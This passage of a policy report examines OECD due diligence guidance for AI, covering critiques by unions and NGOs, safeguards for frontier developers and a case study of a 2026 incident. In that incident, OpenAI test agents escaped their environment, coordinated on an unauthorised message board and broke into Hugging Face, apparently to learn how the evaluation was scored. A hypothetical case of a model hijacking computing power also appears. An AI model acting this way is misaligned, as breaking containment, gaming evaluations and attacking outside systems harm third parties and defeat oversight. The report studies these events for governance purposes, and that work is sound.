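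Step 1 recommends a plan that lets stakeholders, including unions, "assess and monitor" how the company carries out its responsible business processes. Step 3 recommends that companies engage with affected people to devise and implement actions. However, monitoring a company's processes is not quite the same as monitoring risks, and nothing in these passages gives workers a veto or a vote. The OECD also accepts that very large companies may have to consult at a general level, and that consultation on individual products may be practical only in certain high-risk contexts. A warehouse worker might therefore be consulted on the employer's AI policy but not on the choice of the system that sets the pace of work.

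TUAC is right about collective bargaining. The OECD tells companies to respect workers' right to form and join unions, but neither chapter of the guidance mentions bargaining over AI or clauses on AI in collective agreements. For many unions, collective bargaining is the main way to turn consultation into a binding commitment.

OECD Watch is also disappointed that the guidance has no list of harms, but considers it a useful resource. It welcomes the six-step approach, the coverage of suppliers and users as well as developers, and the emphasis on engagement at every step. It would have liked the OECD to explain the gaps in other standards. The OECD names remedy and engagement as weak areas, but doesn't say which frameworks fall short or how.

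OECD Watch's complaint about repressive governments also needs qualifying. The OECD does not identify governments as a distinct group of risky customers, but it does tell companies to avoid contributing to the use of AI against peaceful protest or to the unjust criminalisation of human rights defenders. It also suggests they consider staying out of, or leaving, places where they cannot respect human rights. This advice appears in a box on conflicts between local law and international standards, where a sales team assessing a police contract could easily miss it.

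### What employers want

Business at OECD took part in the consultation, but its view of the final text is harder to establish. Its *Responsible Business Conduct Committee* page lists no paper on the guidance. The OECD released the guidance at the India summit, but Business at OECD does not mention it in a report on its activities there.

Business at OECD's general positions suggest some sympathy for the risk-agnostic approach. Its anniversary paper asks the OECD to avoid "over-prescription regarding specific processes" in future guidance. Its *Business Perspectives on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for AI regulation that builds on existing law and offers "non-exhaustive criteria" to help organisations assess risks. The OECD's severity factors are close to such criteria, but a detailed set of required actions for each harm would not be.

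Employers and unions do agree that guidance should be more practical. Business at OECD wants short texts with step-by-step tools and examples, and 90% of the companies in its survey called practical guidance a high priority. The survey had only 47 respondents, so it is weak evidence about companies in general. Still, a good worked example on hiring software could satisfy both sides better than another table of frameworks.

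### The online tool and early use

The promised online tool could supply such examples. The OECD planned to include new frameworks and use cases in it, and OECD Watch expects the use cases to apply the guidance to specific risks and kinds of company. Such use cases would answer part of the criticism without reopening the negotiated text, but they would not settle the argument over collective bargaining unless the OECD chose to address it. Examples in an online tool might also carry less authority than recommendations that governments had approved.

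AusNCP expected the tool during the anniversary week, but the agenda for the week's main event, the OECD's *Global Forum on Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), lists no launch for it. The OECD did schedule the launch of a similarly named product, the Policy Navigator. *Explore how governments promote responsible business conduct* (2026) describes that product, which contains examples of government policies and is not the AI tool. The OECD could have put the AI tool online without a public session, so the agenda does not show whether it kept to its schedule.

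Evidence on responsible business conduct in general gives reason for caution about uptake. The OECD's *From commitments to action* (2026) reports that about seven in ten global companies make commitments, but only around one in five take important actions in practice. In Business at OECD's survey, 80% of companies said that the MNE Guidelines or OECD due diligence guidance had influenced their approach. None of these figures is about the AI guidance, and a company can be influenced by a text without changing how it treats people.

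OECD Watch encourages civil society groups to cite the guidance in complaints to NCPs. A company could reply that the practical examples are optional and do not suit its circumstances. The complainant would have a stronger case if the company had skipped one of the six steps, because the steps come from the MNE Guidelines.

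## What the guidance asks of frontier developers

The OECD guidance has no separate category for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The OECD puts them in Group 2, the developers and operators, along with any small firm that adapts someone else's model. The safeguards that matter most for advanced models are scattered among the practical examples for the whole group. These examples are optional, so a developer could follow all six steps without adopting every safeguard.

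### Safeguards from training to shutdown

The risk thresholds that a company sets in Step 1 help it choose a response or decide whether to investigate further. The OECD doesn't say what those thresholds should be. One developer might refuse to release a model that gives useful help with biological weapons, while another might call the same model a medium risk because few users would try to build such weapons.

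In Step 2, the OECD says developers should look for possible harm during development, such as model theft and misuse from internal use, as well as after release. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it without the developer's filters or usage limits. In Step 3, the OECD therefore recommends securing the weights, protecting computer systems and watching for insider threats. It doesn't say how strong the security should be, although keeping out a foreign intelligence service is much harder than keeping out an ordinary criminal.

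Under the guidance, a developer that isn't confident it can train a safe model at the planned scale "could consider" training a smaller or weaker one. This is mild wording, given the developer's doubts about safety. Where the risk justifies it, the OECD also recommends red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

The OECD suggests releasing a system gradually as evidence about its risks emerges. A developer might start with a few selected customers, then open access to the public, and perhaps later let anyone download the model. Downloads come last because the developer can't recall downloaded copies. While it controls access, it can check customers' identities, turn away those likely to misuse the system, limit outputs per hour, switch off some capabilities or forbid certain uses.

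Before deployment, the company should also have a response plan. The plan sets out which situations call for intervention, who is on the response team, what decisions each person may make, and how far the procedures bind the company. If the company suspends a model, it should test any repair extensively, ideally with outsiders, and set a "high bar" for returning the model to service. If no repair is good enough, the company may have to retire the model.

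The strongest provision is to stop developing and deploying a system until its risks are manageable. It applies when severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent. Stopping development goes well beyond withdrawing a product. But the OECD doesn't define "imminent" or say who should judge whether the risk has become manageable. In practice, the developer would decide both, at a time when stopping might be most expensive for it.

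### Where the safeguards came from

Several of these examples come from research published in 2023 on extreme risks from AI. The OECD cites a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, when it advises developers to use state-of-the-art safety and alignment techniques (alignment means making a model behave as people intend). For the survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts and received 51 responses in April and May 2023. About half of the respondents worked at AI companies. They rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that at least matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks) should do.

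| Practice in the 2023 survey | Respondents who agreed | Closest example in the OECD guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 98% | General testing and evaluation |
| Commission outside audits of models before release | 98% | Optional outside audits of due diligence results |
| Commission outside red teams before release | 98% | Red teaming where the risk justifies it |
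| Use state-of-the-art alignment techniques | 96% | The same |
| Have and practise an emergency response plan | 96% | A response plan before deployment |
| Release models in stages | 92% | Gradual deployment |
| Pause development if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear | 92% | Stop if significant harm is imminent or severe harm is occurring |
| Check customers' identities | 87% | The same, as something to consider |
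| Contain models with dangerous capabilities | 80% | None |
| Notify people a model will harm, before release | 56% | Consult people who may be affected, before and during a project |

The OECD kept much of this list but dropped or softened some of the most popular items. Nobody in the survey opposed testing for dangerous capabilities, yet none of the guidance's examples mentions such tests by name. The OECD also recommends a halt at a later point than respondents did. They wanted companies to pause when a dangerous capability appeared, which could happen long before anyone was about to be hurt.

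Notifying the people a model would harm was among the least popular ideas in the survey, but consulting such people is central to the OECD's approach. The difference is probably because the survey came from AI safety specialists, while the OECD's method came from decades of work on factories, mines and banks.

The survey is only weak support for any particular safeguard. Schuett and colleagues chose respondents partly from experts they knew, and they kept the statements abstract, which probably raised agreement. The statement on alignment doesn't even mention inverse reinforcement learning, the one technique the OECD names in the passage that cites the survey. (In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers people's goals from their behaviour.)

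The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had more influence on the wording. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapted methods from cybersecurity for AI models that prove dangerous after release. The OECD's response plan repeats much of the paper's plan almost word for word. The OECD's list of measures against misuse also matches the paper's five categories: restrictions on users, frequency of access, capabilities and uses, and shutdown.

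A hypothetical case shows why a plan should specify who has authority to shut down a model. A model hacks into other users' requests to obtain more computing power. The security team works out the problem at five in the morning, when the chief executive is asleep. The team leader consults the plan and shuts the model down without further permission. If the plan had required the chief executive's approval, the model would have kept running.

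The OECD's version is vaguer about when to act. It mentions triggers but gives no example of one. O'Brien and colleagues recommend setting thresholds in advance. In their example, if there is evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, the company calls an emergency meeting and restricts access.

The passage on suspension also changed. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for redeploying a model that could cause "catastrophic failure", while the OECD asks for a high bar when a model could cause "adverse impacts". The OECD cites its own 2025 paper on AI incidents here, so the wording may have changed there first. The new wording covers far more harms, including discrimination and leaks of private data, but almost any general-purpose model can cause some adverse impact. The phrase therefore no longer distinguishes a model that occasionally insults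 people from one that helps to start an epidemic.

O'Brien and colleagues also limited their proposals to models that a company controls through an online interface, because they considered the restrictions largely unenforceable for open-source models. The OECD addresses developers of both kinds, so a company that has published its weights could follow the advice on response plans and still have no way to suspend the model.

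The advice to train a smaller model is worded almost identically to a sentence in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a third source, which the OECD doesn't cite. That paper also recommends delaying or pausing training when test results are sufficiently worrying. It suggests that an outside auditor or regulator might have to approve a risky training run, a suggestion the OECD left out.

### How the guidance compares with other frameworks

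Frontier developers already publish their own safety frameworks, which link dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also uses capability thresholds. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework and expanded its coverage of models that might resist human attempts to direct or shut them down.

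Two government-backed schemes overlap with the guidance. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety chapter for the most advanced models. Companies can use the code to show they meet binding duties in the AI Act. The Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD launched in February 2025, is a questionnaire in which companies describe how they apply the G7's voluntary code.

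| | OECD guidance | Company frameworks | EU code, safety chapter | Hiroshima reporting framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Severity and likelihood of harm, using the company's own thresholds | Mainly a model reaching a dangerous capability | Risk levels that the company defines in advance, based on capabilities | Nothing; companies describe their practices |
| Which risks it names | Examples of high-risk uses, but no required list | A few severe risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control | The company reports how it identifies risks, including those in the G7 code |
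| Who checks | The company, with optional outside audits | The company, often with outside testers | The company, usually outside evaluators, and the EU's AI Office | Readers of the published answers |
| What companies publish | Policies, significant risks, actions and results, subject to business secrecy | The framework and reports on major models | Summaries where necessary; fuller reports go to the AI Office | Their answers |
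| What injured people can claim | Remedy from a company that caused or contributed to the harm | No remedy procedure | No compensation procedure | No remedy procedure |

The guidance has risk-tolerance thresholds but no capability thresholds. Risk-tolerance thresholds measure expected harm, which depends on a guess about what users will do. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, which a developer can test before anyone outside the company uses the model. This makes capability thresholds more useful for new dangers with no record of past incidents, but they work only for dangers that somebody thought to test for.

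The chapter on the six steps and the OECD's glossary also do not mention loss of human control by name, though some passages come close. Step 2 includes a warning that two systems, each harmless alone, may cause harm if they can interact without safeguards. In Step 3, the OECD recommends ways to override or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, and the AI Principles contain a similar provision. A careful developer could infer from these passages that its assessment should cover loss of control, but others could finish the assessment without considering it.

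This omission is harder to excuse because the OECD drew its examples of high-risk uses partly from the Hiroshima Process code, which lists offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves among its risks. The OECD included the code's risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons but left out these two.

The guidance does go further on workers, suppliers, affected communities and remedy. Company frameworks mostly address what a finished or nearly finished model could do, so they do little for a data labeller with trauma or a town whose water a data centre is using up. The 2023 survey had a similar gap. None of its original 50 statements covered the working conditions of people who produce training data, and the subject came up only because a respondent suggested it. The EU code is stronger on outside scrutiny, but it leaves an injured person to seek compensation through the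 courts.

A frontier developer therefore has good reason to use the guidance together with a capability-based framework. Using both would also help it notice risks that it could miss with only one. A developer that looked only at catastrophic risks might overlook harm to its suppliers' workers, and one that ranked risks only from past complaints might miss a harm that had never occurred.

### The Hugging Face break-in

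In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability and had disabled some safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could do. Much of the activity came from a highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI investigating with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. METR reports that about 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

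Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

What follows is this report's own application of the guidance, not a finding by the OECD or a National Contact Point.

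OpenAI most plausibly caused the harm. It built the models, chose the test and disabled safeguards, and the agents were its own systems, not a supplier's or customer's. The OECD reached the same conclusion about Company V, whose model leaked private data. OpenAI could argue that the agents exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software and used login details that third parties had left exposed. On that view, it only contributed to the harm and would owe only part of the remedy. The guidance doesn't explain how to treat a victim or software supplier whose weak security made an attack easier. The argument for "cause" still seems stronger, because those weaknesses would not have led to harm on this occasion without OpenAI's agents.

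**Step 2.** The guidance clearly covers a model that never left the company, because the OECD tells developers to consider risks during development. This is an advantage over some binding law. Constantin reports that the EU's rules may not cover the model OpenAI blames, presumably because the company had not put it on the market. OpenAI should have assessed what the agents could do to outsiders, and done so again after the signs in May. The guidance's warning about interacting systems describes part of the danger well. The phrase "misuse from internal use" fits less well, since no employee told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

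**Step 3.** Testing dangerous abilities is a safety measure, and switching off safeguards can make the results more accurate. The OECD recommends red teaming but gives no example of how to contain a model during these tests, although most respondents to the 2023 survey supported containment. The OECD's general advice on cybersecurity and monitoring still applies. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the safeguards OpenAI uses for released products would have detected the incident as unsafe, so the company could have used better monitoring.

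The guidance is less clear about when OpenAI should have stopped. An escape from a test environment in May was a serious warning, but the OECD doesn't say whether such an escape makes harm "imminent". By the time the agents were attacking Hugging Face, harm was under way and OpenAI should at least have halted the evaluation. The guidance leaves open whether OpenAI should also have stopped training the model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. By November 2026, OpenAI was monitoring most uses of its models, including every internal use that involved tools.

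**Step 5.** On 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, OpenAI released a technical report and a public statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It also posts monthly updates on a page titled *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, where it explains that it first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem and later concluded that the models had used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. These publications cover much of what the OECD expects companies to publish about incidents. The OECD also expects companies to give relevant information to affected organisations, such as Hugging Face, in good time, but it sets no deadline. Under the EU code, companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model the code covers.

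The guidance doesn't require an independent investigation after an incident. OpenAI allowed one anyway, and the investigators reported that the company had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Six days is a short time for an investigation, though. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for deeper inquiries into whether particular training runs produced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. A full inquiry could take weeks or months. The guidance's optional audits could include such work, but a developer could skip it.

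Under **Step 6**, OpenAI owes a remedy to those affected if it caused the harm. That could mean paying for investigation and repairs, helping anyone whose data the agents exposed, and changing its procedures to prevent a repeat. OpenAI's published plan covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response, but its headings don't include compensation. The company may have dealt with that privately.

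The guidance also leaves unclear whether Hugging Face itself has a claim. Step 6 refers to restoring an "affected person or persons", which may not include a company. However, the glossary supports including Hugging Face, because it counts affected organisations as stakeholders and includes harm to property in its definition of an AI incident. Users whose private information was exposed would have a simpler case, because the MNE Guidelines clearly cover privacy.
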